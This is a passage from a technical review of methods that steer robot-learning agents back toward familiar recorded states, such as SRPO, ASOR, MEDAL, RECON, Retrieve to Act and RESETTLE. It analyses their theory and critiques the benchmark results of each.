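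The last condition, which Xue and colleagues call mild, usually fails for robots whose actions vary continuously, because an action very close to the best one earns almost as much reward and the action gap is therefore zero. The theorem applies better when the agent has only a few distinct actions to choose from.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the old route can still be a good one when they fail. For example, the wind test breaks the first condition because the point can move from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in one step in calm air, but advances at most 0.8 against the wind. Its best route is still the old straight line.

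### How strong can the wind get?

The wind test narrowly satisfies the premise. The point can push with up to 1 against a wind that lifts it by at most 0.9, so it can hold its line, but not its old speed. The state includes the point's velocity. If that velocity reflects actual movement, the recorded runs could reach a forward speed of 1, while a point in the wind can reach only 0.8, so its position can match one from the recorded runs even when its full state does not.

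If the wind instead lifted the point by 1.1 per step, the point would rise by 0.1 per step even at full downward force. By the time it had travelled as far forward as the goal, it would be about 12 units too high. A matching bonus would still reward the agent for moving towards a line it could not stay on. But an agent that only maximised reward would fail too, because the goal is on that line and has a radius of 2 units. Strengthening the wind everywhere therefore makes the task impossible for both methods, so it can't be used to tell which copes better.

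A strong wind over part of the course would be a better test. The lift could be 1.2 between x = 40 and x = 60, and 0.85 elsewhere. Crossing the band takes 25 steps, during which the point rises by 5 units whatever it does. It can then regain 0.15 units per step, so it needs about 33 of the 50 steps left before the goal to get back to the line. The task is still possible, but only for an agent that leaves the old line for a while.

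A matching agent's bonus would shrink as the agent drifted upwards, so it might well turn back and wait just before the band, where it can stay on the line. The bonus there would fall as its own visits accumulated, so it might eventually set off again. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### A grid with moving lava

*Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Xue, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example in which the premise fails. An agent crosses a grid from a start cell to a goal cell. One block of lava is always in row 1, and a second is in row 2, 3, 4 or 5, depending on the run. The reward is −0.02 for each step and 1 for reaching the goal, and entering lava ends the run.

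Moving the second block of lava changes which cells the agent can enter, so the best path differs between layouts. An agent drawn towards the states on the old best path might head for a cell that it can no longer reach.

Their remedy is to match only globally accessible states. A state is globally accessible if, under every version of the dynamics being considered, some policy has a chance of visiting it. In the grid, this leaves out any cell that lava sometimes covers.

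The definition applies to each state separately, so it can miss a blocked route. In the band of strong wind, the point could still visit (50, 0) by entering the band 2.5 units below the line, and it could visit any other single position on the line inside the band in the same way. Each of these positions is accessible, but no policy can follow the line from one to the next.

### What does the performance bound guarantee?

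Xue, Feng and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well an agent performs if its state distribution stays close to the best policy's distribution over globally accessible states:

agent's return ≥ best return − (2R_s + 6λ + 2R_max ε)/(1 − γ).

The theorem assumes that whatever the agent can do in one step in one environment, it can do in at most M steps in every other. R_s is the most reward it can lose by taking the longer route. When M is 1 and R_s is 0, this assumption reduces to the one-step condition in the 2023 theorem. For the lava grid, M is 3 and R_s is 0.03.

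λ limits how sharply the reward changes with the action. It is 0 in the grid, because the reward depends only on where the agent goes, and 0.1 in HalfCheetah, which penalises effort. R_max is the largest reward for one step, and ε is the remaining mismatch between the two state distributions. The agent can make ε small only if it spends nearly all its time in globally accessible states, because the target distribution gives no weight to any others.

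Dividing by 1 − γ adds these losses up over time. The resulting bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the task, whereas several earlier bounds grow with the square of that length.

With γ at 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ is the same as multiplying by 100. In the lava grid, R_s contributes 2 × 0.03 × 100 = 6. If ε is 0.01, the mismatch contributes another 2. The best possible return is below 1, so the theorem guarantees only a return of at least about −7. An agent that wandered forever, losing 0.02 per step, would score −2, which is the worst possible score. The guarantee is lower than that, so it has no practical use here.

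The bound is more informative in HalfCheetah, where R_max is 4.8. If detours lose no reward and ε is again 0.01, the loss is at most 60 + 9.6, or about 70. An agent that earned the largest reward at every step would have a return of 480.

The detour term also seems to contain a sign error. Two extra steps in the grid reduce the return by 0.04 through penalties and by up to 0.02 more by delaying the reward at the goal. These losses should total about 0.06, but the definition of R_s lets them partly cancel. The preprint's proof has the same problem, since it adds the detour's rewards where it should subtract them. Correcting the sign would roughly double the detour term in the grid, from 6 to 12.

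Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very weak. If one cell on the best path in some layouts carried a reward of −100, R_s would be about 100, in a task where the best return is 1. They add that this would not harm the algorithm in practice. They may be right, but one would want a guarantee when a single state can carry a penalty 100 times the best return.

### Does ignoring inaccessible states help?

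Both papers turn their theory into an add-on for other learning algorithms. State regularized policy optimization (SRPO), from 2023, ranks the states in each batch by estimated value, trains a discriminator to tell the best-ranked states from the rest, and uses the discriminator's output as a bonus. Accessible state oriented regularization (ASOR), from 2025, uses the discriminator to pick out high-value states that agents also visit often across the different dynamics.

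ASOR treats frequently visited states as accessible, which requires data from several environments. A single-life agent has data from only one, so it cannot tell in advance which familiar states have become inaccessible.

The experiments also differ from the single-life setting because agents train on several versions of the dynamics, with rewards and many attempts. The results show whether matching helps an agent learn from mixed experience, so they are only indirect evidence about recovery.

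For the offline tests, Xue, Feng and colleagues collected data from three simulated robots under normal conditions, with three times the body mass, and in a medium ten times as dense. Each robot had four datasets of different quality, and the scores below are averages over all twelve. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 1.

| Method | How it learns | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BCO | Infers the actions behind recorded states and copies them | 0.11 |
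| CQL | Maximises reward, with cautious value estimates | 0.25 |
| MAPLE | Maximises reward and infers the current dynamics | 0.36 |
| MAPLE with SRPO | Adds matching to high-value states | 0.40 |
| MAPLE with ASOR | Adds matching to high-value, often-visited states | 0.45 |

BCO's low score is weak evidence against matching, because BCO clones inferred actions regardless of how good the recorded behaviour was. GAIL is a closer comparison, and it averaged 0.11 in the 2023 tests, which also used data from changed dynamics. MAPLE averaged 0.53 in those tests, and MAPLE with SRPO averaged 0.61. In both studies, matching alone did badly and matching combined with reward did best.

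SRPO matched or beat plain MAPLE on ten of the twelve datasets in the 2025 tests, although it does not consider whether the agent can reach good states. The changes in mass and density in these tests probably left most of those states within reach.

ASOR's lead over SRPO comes mostly from two datasets. On medium-quality data from Hopper, a one-legged robot, ASOR scored 0.71 ± 0.14 against SRPO's 0.48 ± 0.04. On medium-quality data from Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it scored 0.49 ± 0.04 against 0.32 ± 0.17. Each of these results comes from only four runs. Over the other ten datasets, the lead averages about 0.03.

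When Xue, Feng and colleagues removed visit counts from ASOR, its average score fell from 0.45 to 0.39, about SRPO's level. The whole drop came from Hopper, whose score went from 0.58 to 0.38, while the other two robots' scores barely changed. Consistent with their explanation, ASOR helped least in separate online tests in HalfCheetah, where the robot can't fall over and most states therefore stay accessible when the dynamics change.

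The most direct evidence of harm comes from a game in which agents had to cross ten maps where trampolines, conveyor belts and floors behaved differently from map to map. The base algorithm was PPO.

| Measure | PPO | PPO with SRPO | PPO with ASOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.361 ± 0.009 | 0.376 ± 0.006 | 0.387 ± 0.005 |
| Trapped rate | 0.012 ± 0.009 | 0.038 ± 0.015 | 0.005 ± 0.005 |
| Unnecessary jumps | 0.064 ± 0.003 | 0.040 ± 0.003 | 0.029 ± 0.003 |
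| Total reward | 0.329 ± 0.308 | 0.337 ± 0.257 | 0.554 ± 0.336 |

SRPO, which matches states without considering whether the agent can reach them, tripled the rate at which agents got trapped. This would be expected if the bonus drew agents towards places they couldn't reach, but the results vary enough that chance could explain much of the increase. The difference in trapping rate between PPO and ASOR is smaller still. SRPO also raised the success rate slightly.

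Xue, Feng and colleagues suggest that blind matching teaches agents to jump unnecessarily, since good runs on hilly maps include many jumps. Their figures don't support this, because SRPO agents made fewer unnecessary jumps than agents with no matching.

The lava grid results were similarly mixed. SRPO barely improved on PPO, while ASOR improved on it a great deal. But PPO did badly with or without SRPO when the movable lava lay in row 5. Matching therefore failed to fix a problem that the reward-driven agent already had, which is less serious than causing it.

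### When the records don't contain the goal

A goal can be easy to reach and still be missing from the records. In the kitchen task, though, the records probably include the goal of having both doors closed, and only the starting state is new. Every practice run began with one door already closed, so closing the other left both closed.

Suppose instead that the other door had always stood open during practice. The agent would have seen the microwave closed and the cabinet closed, but never both closed at once. The density of the records at the goal would be zero, so the ideal bonus there would be zero too. QWALE's value weights couldn't raise it, because they multiply that density. After closing one door, the agent would be in a familiar state and earn a bonus for staying there, which it would lose by closing the second.

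The kitchen's dense task reward might still lead the agent to close the second door. A sparse reward would give the agent no guidance towards the goal until it got there by chance. Giving each door its own discriminator might help, because a closed cabinet would then count as familiar whether the microwave was open or closed. This would work only if a designer knew which parts of the state could vary separately, and Chen and colleagues did not test anything like it.

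### Poor and unsafe records

An agent with records of bad behaviour may return to bad states. In the 2023 study, Xue and colleagues guided new Hopper policies with the state distributions of a random, a medium-quality and an expert policy, in a medium ten times as dense. The new policy scored 44 when guided by the random policy's states, 913 with the medium-quality policy's and 3,748 with the expert's. There was no unguided policy for comparison, so we can't tell whether the poor records did harm or just failed to help.

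In the 2025 tests with data from random behaviour, MAPLE, SRPO and ASOR all scored 0.22 on Walker2d and between 0.20 and 0.22 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, matching raised the score from 0.12 with MAPLE to 0.25 with SRPO and 0.32 with ASOR. Matching to the better part of poor records therefore helped one robot and neither helped nor visibly harmed the other two.

Recorded behaviour can also be unsafe, though none of these experiments used such records. Suppose a kitchen robot's fastest recorded runs swing its arm close to a shelf of glasses without ever touching one. If the robot is rewarded only for closing doors, the value function will assign high values to the states in those fast swings, and QWALE would then give them extra weight. The weighting discourages dangerous behaviour only to the extent that the reward penalises it.

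Even a well-designed reward gives limited protection, because QWALE's weights span a narrow range. A dangerous state can still receive a larger bonus than a safe one if it appears three times as often in the records. A designer could delete dangerous runs from the records, but would first have to identify them.

### When the discriminator learns the wrong thing

A discriminator learns whatever separates recorded states from new ones, and those differences may have nothing to do with the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) showed that this can badly hurt performance. They used a simulated robot arm that had to learn to lift a red block from camera images and 100 human demonstrations. An agent earned 1 point for each step on which it had solved the task, up to 200.

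An improved version of GAIL scored about 165 with only the red block on the table, but about 30 after Żołna and colleagues added a blue and a green block that were irrelevant to the task. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations, so it could identify a new scene from the block positions alone, regardless of how well the arm was doing.

Two checks support this explanation. GAIL did much better when the agent's practice runs started with blocks in positions copied from the demonstrations. When Żołna and colleagues showed the discriminator 25 demonstrations it had not trained on, it classed them as the agent's own behaviour.

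The problem gets worse as the agent improves. At first the discriminator can separate the two groups by whether the arm lifts the block. Once the agent lifts it too, only irrelevant differences remain. General methods for keeping a network simple don't solve this, because the discriminator has to use block positions to judge the task.

To fix this, Żołna and colleagues collected pairs of scenes that differ only in irrelevant ways and penalised the discriminator for telling them apart. They used the first ten frames of each run, when neither the human nor the agent has yet done anything useful. The agent then scored about 180 with the extra blocks present. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead trains the discriminator to rely on features whose link to expert behaviour holds across different parts of the data.

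Using the first frames would backfire for a single-life agent. When somebody has moved the mug, its position is the main difference between the opening frames of the trial and those of the practice runs. Penalising the discriminator for using this difference would train it to ignore the mug, and the bonus would no longer reward the gripper for bringing it back. The improved version of GAIL also restarts runs early to keep successful behaviour out of the agent's data, which a single-life agent can't do.

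In QWALE's tests, the discriminator's input was a short list of numbers, so it had far fewer irrelevant details to learn from than one that uses images. It still had some, such as the goal position, which is part of the state in the mug task. Practice runs used four goals and a trial has only one, so if the practice runs used all four equally, only a quarter of their records share the trial's goal. An ideal discriminator would then lower the bonus from 0.69 to 0.22 in states that are otherwise equally common in both sets of data.

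That reduction applies equally across the table, so it weakens the signal without changing its direction. A feature that never appears in the records, such as a scratch on the camera lens, would be worse. An ideal discriminator could then identify every new state as new, and the bonus would vanish everywhere, just as it does far from the recorded data. Żołna and colleagues simulated such a discriminator. Their agents earned about half the usual reward with one block on the table and learned almost nothing with three.

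### Permanent mistakes

Chen and colleagues excluded permanent mistakes from their tests. Outside the simulator, a robot can knock a glass off a table or drive over a ledge, and guiding the robot towards familiar states will not undo the damage.

Long trials make such accidents more likely. Suppose a cheetah had a 1 in 100,000 chance of permanently breaking a leg at each step. It would avoid this in about 48% of runs lasting 74,300 steps, QWALE's average, and 28% of runs lasting 128,900 steps, the average for fine-tuned SAC. If the risk per step is the same for both, finishing sooner is safer, but more than half of the QWALE runs would still end with a broken leg.

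However, the risk per step may differ, partly because of familiarity. Success was possible from every state in a successful run when it was recorded. An agent that stays near such runs avoids untested states, which is a sensible precaution as long as the hazards haven't moved.

Familiar states can become dangerous when the hazards change. Xue, Feng and colleagues describe a car that can cross junctions safely at high speed in light traffic but would risk a collision in dense traffic. If the records come from light traffic, a matching bonus would favour driving fast even in dense traffic, where driving slowly is safe but unfamiliar.

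Restricting the match to accessible states doesn't necessarily solve this. The car can still enter a crowded junction at high speed, so that state is accessible by the formal definition, even though the car can't keep driving that way without crashing. ASOR's filter might exclude the state in practice, because cars that crash don't go on to earn high rewards, but ASOR would have to learn this from crashes.

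Agents in the grid can learn to avoid lava because they get many runs, and entering it ends only the current one. A single-life agent that enters lava gets no chance to use what it has learned. QWALE's bonus doesn't help it avoid lava either, because an ideal discriminator assigns zero to every state that the records don't cover, whether it is the edge of a cliff or a harmless patch of floor.

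## Do other methods that steer agents back to known states show the same benefit?

An agent that practises for a long time without resets has to recover from trouble repeatedly, so matching has more chances to help it than in a single life. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahmad and Finn, 2022) introduces MEDAL, a method designed for this kind of practice.

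### Returning in order to practise

MEDAL trains two policies. The forward policy maximises the task reward. When it reaches the goal or runs out of steps, the backward policy tries to return the agent to a known state, meaning one that appears in a small set of demonstrations, so that the forward policy can try again. The backward policy's only reward is −log(1 − C(s)), where C is a discriminator trained to tell demonstrated states from the states that the backward policy visits. This reward is QWALE's bonus without the value weights.

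Earlier methods of this kind brought the agent back to where it started. Sharma, Ahmad and Finn instead target the whole demonstrated route, because some states on it are close to the goal and make the reward easier to find. They rely on a theoretical result from 2002. It limits how far a policy can fall short of the best one, and the limit is proportional to the largest value, over all states, of

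ρ*(s)/μ(s),

where ρ*(s) is how often the best policy visits state s and μ(s) is how often practice starts there. Suppose the best policy spends 2% of its time in some state near the goal. If 0.1% of attempts start there, the ratio for that state is 20, and if 2% do, it is 1. If none do, the ratio is infinite and the result guarantees nothing.

The MEDAL experiments used three sparse-reward tasks: the mug task, closing a door, and picking up a peg and inserting it into a hole. Resets came only after hundreds of thousands of steps. The scores below are the final forward policy's average returns over five runs, with a maximum of 1.

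| Method | What the second policy aims for | Mug | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | (no second policy) | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FBRL | Starting states | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| R3L | Novel states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL | States suited to the forward policy's progress | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| MEDAL | Demonstrated states | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| SAC with regular resets | (no second policy) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

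SAC alone had the same demonstrations in its memory, so comparing it with MEDAL is a fair test of a purely reward-driven agent against one that also returns to known states. MEDAL did much better. But on the first two tasks, most of the other second policies did nearly as well as MEDAL, and on the mug task even a policy that looked for novel states was good enough. Much of the gain on these tasks seems to come from having any second policy that sets up fresh attempts.

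The peg task is better evidence that returning to familiar states helps. The robot can push the peg into places from which it is hard to retrieve, and MEDAL was the only method that learned the task without regular resets. However, MEDAL's score of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.16 and is far below the 1.00 that SAC achieved with regular resets.

Two further tests help isolate the effect of matching. The agent learned more slowly when the backward policy matched starting states instead of demonstrated ones, with everything else unchanged. A version of GAIL with no second policy got much worse once regular resets stopped, so matching demonstrations was not enough by itself.

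### Why practice differs from a single attempt

In the single-life Tabletop test, MEDAL succeeded 3 times out of 10, compared with 7 for fine-tuned SAC and 9 for QWALE. The difference from SAC could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), but the difference from QWALE probably isn't (p = 0.02).

During repeated practice, the time an agent spends going back is useful because each return allows another attempt, which can improve the forward policy. A single life ends at the first success, so improving the policy after that has no benefit.

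MEDAL's use of two separate policies also causes problems. The backward policy gets no reward for finishing the task, so it may carry the mug away from the goal to some other demonstrated state. The forward policy gets no reward for matching demonstrated states, so when it is in control and the agent is in an unfamiliar state, it has no more guidance than SAC. QWALE gives both rewards to one policy and favours the recorded states nearest to success, which suits an agent that only needs to finish the task once.

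### Following the density of the demonstrations

Another early method, from *Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022), was designed specifically for recovery. It added a recovery policy to a real robot arm that had learned by behaviour cloning from camera images. A gripper position counts as a known state if it is common in the demonstrations, given the objects' starting positions and whether the gripper is holding anything.

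The method first trains an encoder E that turns each image into a point in three-dimensional space. Training pushes it to satisfy

E(next image) = E(image) + a,

where a is the movement the arm made between the two images. A direction in this space is therefore also a movement that the arm can make. A second network estimates the density ρ of the demonstrations at each point, and the recovery policy moves the arm in the direction in which ρ rises fastest. The arm carries out a weighted average of the cloned action and the recovery action, with more weight on recovery where the density is low.

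How well this works far from the data depends on whether the arm follows the slope of the density or of its logarithm. For a single bell-shaped density, the slope at five standard deviations from the centre is about 30,000 times smaller than at one. The arm would hardly move, for the same reason that an ideal discriminator gives no guidance far from the records. The slope of the logarithm keeps growing with distance. The paper's formulas use the density itself, but with its published settings the recovery policy would then never get more than 2% of the weight. The settings make sense if ρ is the logarithm, so the robot probably used that.

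The main task was to pick up a small cylinder and drop it into a larger one. The table shows how often the arm completed each task.

| Test | Cloning alone | Cloning with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 25% | 55% |
| Recorded actions one step out of time with the images | 0% | 50% |
| Gripper displaced at the start | 10% | 70% |
| Pushing the cylinder instead of lifting it | 20% | 25% |

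The second row resembles the wind test because the recorded actions were wrong but the recorded states were still right. A method that follows only states should cope with that, and this one did. The displaced-gripper test favoured the method because Reichlin and colleagues put the cylinder where the cloned policy could already complete the task. The gain in pushing is tiny. In ordinary runs, with 20 trials per version, the improvement in completed tasks has a p-value of about 0.1.

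A year later, Kim and colleagues' *SeRO* (2023) applied the idea to reinforcement learning by rewarding the agent for returning to states it knew from training.

### Arms that start in the wrong place

Many robot policies are now vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Two methods from October 2026 steer the arm from outside such a policy, without changing its weights.

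The first method, from *Retrieve to Act* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026), moves an arm in an unfamiliar pose to one typical of the starting poses in successful demonstrations before the task begins. A diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, chooses that pose. In training, it learns to predict the random noise added to a demonstration's starting joint angles, given the noisy angles and the instruction. At deployment, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until it has a plausible set of starting angles, so the target doesn't depend on the arm's current pose. In effect, the robot resets its own arm but not the objects. A scripted move to an average starting pose might work just as well and would be a useful comparison.

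During the task, the method looks up segments of past demonstrations that resemble the robot's recent motion and the policy's current plan. It ignores the camera images in this search, so a strange view can't mislead it directly. The arm then executes

policy's action + S × (retrieved action − policy's action),

where a small trained network sets S between 0 and 1 for each direction of movement. In one simulated run with an altered camera angle, the unaided policy put down a can of soup and went on pushing, and never went back for the cream cheese. In the corrected run, the retrieved segment showed the gripper letting go and rising. The arm rose by 1.2 cm instead of the 0.2 cm that the policy proposed, and finished the task.

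The second method is that of Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RESETTLE*. It intervenes only when the policy seems unsure. These policies generate actions from random noise, so two samples in the same situation can differ. If they differ more than in 95% of cases from the training data, twice in a row, RESETTLE finds the most similar camera frame among successful demonstrations of the same task. It moves the arm one small step towards the pose recorded with that frame, with a learned correction for differences in the scene, and hands back control. (RoboRecover, by contrast, returns a robot to an earlier state.)

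Both teams used LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that changes one aspect of a familiar task at a time. The table gives success rates without and with each method for two of the benchmark's seven kinds of change.

| Method | Policy | Arm starts in a new pose | Object layout changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve to Act | GR00T N1.7 | 45.8% → 94.9% | 71.8% → 78.3% |
| Retrieve to Act | StableVLA | 50.6% → 98.6% | 78.5% → 79.7% |
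| Retrieve to Act | π0.5 | 75.3% → 97.2% | 87.0% → 87.7% |
| RESETTLE | FastWAM | 44.4% → 61.1% | 61.1% → 66.4% |
| RESETTLE | π0.5 | 63.6% → 81.4% | 78.8% → 80.3% |
| RESETTLE | QwenPI | 61.0% → 82.4% | 79.1% → 80.1% |

(π0.5 has different scores without help in the two studies, so the methods can't be ranked against each other from these figures.)

Going back to a known pose works very well when only the arm is out of place. The physics is the same and the objects are in their usual places, so the old route to the goal is still good. The gains are small when the objects change. Neither method tries to put an object back where it was, and a moved object can make the old route wrong. QWALE, by contrast, can reward an agent for bringing a mug back. These results therefore provide little evidence about a task like Tabletop, where the mug has moved.

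Both studies also tested parts of their methods separately, which shows how much returning to a known state contributes. RESETTLE without its learned correction moves the arm towards the recorded pose, and this alone produced between 72% and 79% of the gain from new starting poses.

Retrieve to Act reports that removing the initial correction cut success from 87.5% to 49.9% on a set of longer tasks started from new poses. The contribution of the retrieved motions is less clear, because the paper's results conflict on how well the policy does unaided. One table gives it 60.0%, which would mean that retrieval without the initial correction made things worse. But a separate run-by-run comparison reports a gain of 56 points from the full method, which implies that the unaided policy succeeded only about 31% of the time and that retrieval helped even without the correction.

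When the arm executed the retrieved past actions without blending them with the policy's own, its average success across all seven kinds of change fell to 1.2%, compared with 77.1% for the policy alone.

The methods also helped on real robots. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, Retrieve to Act raised the success rate from 30% to 80% for putting a banana in a pot and from 10% to 45% for putting a cube in a drawer. RESETTLE raised the average score from 67% to 79% for one policy and from 86% to 93% for another, with each policy tested on four tasks and 20 trials per task.

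A robot can still succeed in an unfamiliar situation, so unfamiliarity is an imperfect guide to when to send it back. An earlier method, Latent Policy Barrier, intervenes when the robot's situation is too far from expert data. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that for larger, more general policies, these distances overlapped more between successful and failed runs, which made them less useful for detecting errors. RESETTLE's test is also imperfect. Depending on the kind of change, it fired in 78% to 100% of failed runs, but also in 9% to 43% of successful ones. It can also miss a policy that is consistently wrong, because two samples of the same mistake agree.

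### Practising near the edge of the known

*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RECON, a method that changes what an agent experiences in training and adds nothing at deployment. Its agents learn from expert demonstrations and never receive the task reward. They also learn a world model, a network that predicts what happens after each action, and practise mostly inside it.

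A world model is unreliable where it has little data. RECON builds on conservative model-based imitation learning (CMIL), which therefore rewards the policy for resembling the expert and penalises it for entering states where the model is uncertain. But if this cautious policy also collects all the data, the model never improves just outside the expert's usual states, where a small mistake takes the agent.

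RECON adds a second policy, the explorer, which only collects data. The two rewards are

main policy: D − 10U
explorer: D + 10UG,

where D is a discriminator's score for resembling the expert, U is the model's uncertainty and G is recoverability. To estimate G, RECON takes the last state of an imagined explorer run and lets the main policy continue from there for five imagined steps. It then checks how expert-like the last three steps look. G is 0.5 if the best of them scores as high as the main policy's recent average, about 0.73 if it scores 0.05 more, and about 0.12 if it scores 0.1 less.

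The explorer therefore looks for states that the model predicts poorly but from which the main policy can probably return. During training, it controls 150 of every 500 steps, ten steps at a time.

Chen, Wang and colleagues then compared the main policy alone with CMIL under random noise in its actions, delays of one or two steps, and nine other disturbances, including sudden pushes, weaker actions, and changes in mass and friction. Each cell gives the average over three training runs, first for CMIL and then for RECON. The values are total reward for Hopper and Walker and success rate for the rest.

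| Task | No disturbance | Noise | Delay | Other disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 906 → 909 | 863 → 882 | 409 → 596 | 864 → 916 |
| Walker | 421 → 594 | 402 → 573 | 133 → 185 | 379 → 515 |
| Open a drawer | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 95% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| Close a tap | 30% → 70% | 15% → 75% | 5% → 85% | 16% → 66% |
| Press a handle | 75% → 70% | 68% → 78% | 80% → 80% | 78% → 86% |
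| Hammer | 0% → 3% | 8% → 6% | 8% → 26% | 10% → 4% |
| U-shaped maze | 40% → 45% | 32% → 38% | 37% → 44% | 33% → 38% |
| Point maze | 41% → 100% | 42% → 99% | 30% → 100% | 16% → 47% |

RECON did better in 19 of the 24 comparisons with a disturbance, worse in four and the same in one. However, a policy that is better to begin with will usually be better under disturbance too. With a delay, Walker kept 32% of its undisturbed reward under CMIL and 31% under RECON, so RECON's policy earned more reward but was no more robust to the delay. Hopper is stronger evidence that RECON improves robustness, because the two methods were level without disturbance, but with a delay CMIL kept 45% of its reward and RECON 66%. Each method had only three runs, and the averages can be erratic. In the hammer task, for example, CMIL succeeded more often with disturbances than without.

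The test most relevant to recovery removed G, so the explorer looked for uncertainty of any kind. Early learning sometimes held up, but later performance suffered, most clearly in Walker and the point maze. This fits the single-life study, where a bonus for novelty alone did not help overall. New experience seems more useful when the agent can get back to familiar states afterwards.

### Which rivals did these methods beat?

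Among the methods with results above, only MEDAL was compared with an agent that kept learning from task reward, which is the comparison needed to judge whether steering agents towards known states helps them recover better than maximising reward alone. MEDAL performed clearly better in repeated practice but worse in the single-life test. ROAM also outperformed a reward-driven agent, but it works by choosing among behaviours rather than returning to recorded states.

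Back to the Manifold, Retrieve to Act and RESETTLE mainly show that an imitator recovers better with help than without it. Beating an unaided imitator is easier than beating an agent that maximises reward, because an imitator with fixed weights can't learn during its attempt. In the single-life study, behaviour cloning did far worse than fine-tuned SAC.

Pham and colleagues included one competing method that uses reward. It asks a vision-language model to write a reward function for the scene, then steers the frozen policy's actions towards higher reward. When the arm started in a new pose, this method lowered π0.5's success rate from 73.3% to 44.3%, while Retrieve to Act raised it to 96.9%. They attribute the failure partly to the quality of the generated rewards. The policy also did not learn from those rewards, so the result does not show how a trained reward-driven agent would compare.

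RECON's disturbance tests compare two agents that both try to match an expert. Behaviour cloning and three other imitation methods appear only in the tests without disturbance, where RECON performed best or close to best on all eight tasks.

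## Do large pretrained policies recover better when trained by imitation or by reward?

Retrieve to Act and RESETTLE steer a vision-language-action model without changing its weights, but the model itself can also be trained to recover. In a controlled comparison from 2025, a model trained by reward handled moved objects much better than one trained to copy demonstrations, while the two did about equally well when only the scene's appearance changed.

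A vision-language-action model usually starts as a network trained on internet data to relate images to text. Engineers then train it on robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, divides the range of each component of a movement into 256 bins and learns to predict the right bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 instead learn to turn random noise into a short sequence of actions.

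In both designs, the usual training loss compares the model's action with the recorded action in each recorded situation. This is very large-scale behaviour cloning rather than distribution matching, and it carries the same risk of compounding errors. Comparisons between imitation and reward training therefore give only indirect evidence about whether agents should return to familiar states.

### How well do these models recover from mistakes?

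Benchmarks for robot policies usually start each trial from a prepared scene. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts trials in the middle of a task that has already gone wrong. The simulator replays recorded actions up to a deviation, such as a lost grip or a reach for the wrong object. The policy then takes over with the original instruction and a full allowance of steps, so every policy faces the same difficulty.

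The benchmark has 2,000 of these scenarios, split evenly between the LIBERO and RoboTwin platforms, and reserves 200 from each for testing. The RoboTwin scenarios all come from failed runs by four policies. Policies fail less often on LIBERO, so its test set has only 42 scenarios from failed runs. Another 127 come from runs in which random noise disturbed the first 150 actions. In the other 31, a person steered the arm into trouble and then completed the task to show that it was still possible.

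Li and colleagues tested six policies on each platform.

| Platform | Policy | Success from a normal start | Success after a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
| LIBERO | Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| LIBERO | UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| LIBERO | Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| LIBERO | Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| RoboTwin | X-VLA | 54.33% | 49.83% |
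| RoboTwin | LingBot-VLA | 64.33% | 43.20% |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | 42.67% | 33.03% |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 34.50% | 32.60% |
| RoboTwin | Fast-WAM | 81.00% | 49.33% |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VA | 83.75% | 59.50% |

Success from a normal start does not reliably predict recovery. UnifoLM had the best score on LIBERO from normal starts, but after a deviation it scored 16.4 points lower than π0.5 (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 23.8). Li and colleagues suggest that π0.5 benefits from its varied training data and from predicting subtasks while acting. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and the benchmark does not compare imitation with reward.

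Robustness to a changed scene is also a poor guide to recovery. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scene before the robot starts, Fast-WAM scored 51.5%, the lowest of four policies that another team had tested together. But after a deviation on LIBERO, it did better than every other policy except π0.5.

The absolute recovery rates depend heavily on how Li and colleagues chose the scenarios. Four of the six policies on each platform attempted every candidate deviation five times, and Li and colleagues kept only those with 2 to 18 successes in the 20 attempts. This removed deviations that almost any policy can fix and those that almost none can. They also dropped deviations that the original run went on to correct. π0.5's 64.40% is therefore its success rate on moderately hard deviations, not on mistakes in general.

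The choice of scenarios also affects the ranking on RoboTwin. Policies recovered in only 15% to 20% of trials that began from their own failures. Of the 200 test scenarios, 83 came from SmolVLA's failures and none came from those of LingBot-VA, which had the best score. SmolVLA succeeded about 44% of the time on the 117 scenarios that didn't come from its own failures, compared with 33% overall.

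### Going back, or copying a rescue

Li and colleagues tried two remedies with π0.5 on LIBERO. One returns the robot to its situation 30 steps before the deviation. The other hands control for 30 steps to a correction policy trained on other policies' successful recoveries in scenarios where π0.5 usually failed. They also tested each remedy with a monitor, a vision-language model trained to recognise when a run has gone off course. Here π0.5 keeps control until the monitor detects a deviation.

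| Remedy | Recovery rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | |
| Return to an earlier state | 74.0% | 9.6 |
| Return when the monitor detects trouble | 77.0% | 12.6 |
| Learned correction | 71.2% | 6.8 |
| Learned correction when the monitor detects trouble | 75.5% | 11.1 |

Going back helped more than the learned correction, but it is also a much larger intervention. Without the monitor, the trial starts 30 steps earlier, which returns both the arm and the objects to their earlier positions, whereas a real robot would have to undo its own mistake. The result shows that π0.5 does better from a less disturbed state, but not that it can reach such a state on its own.

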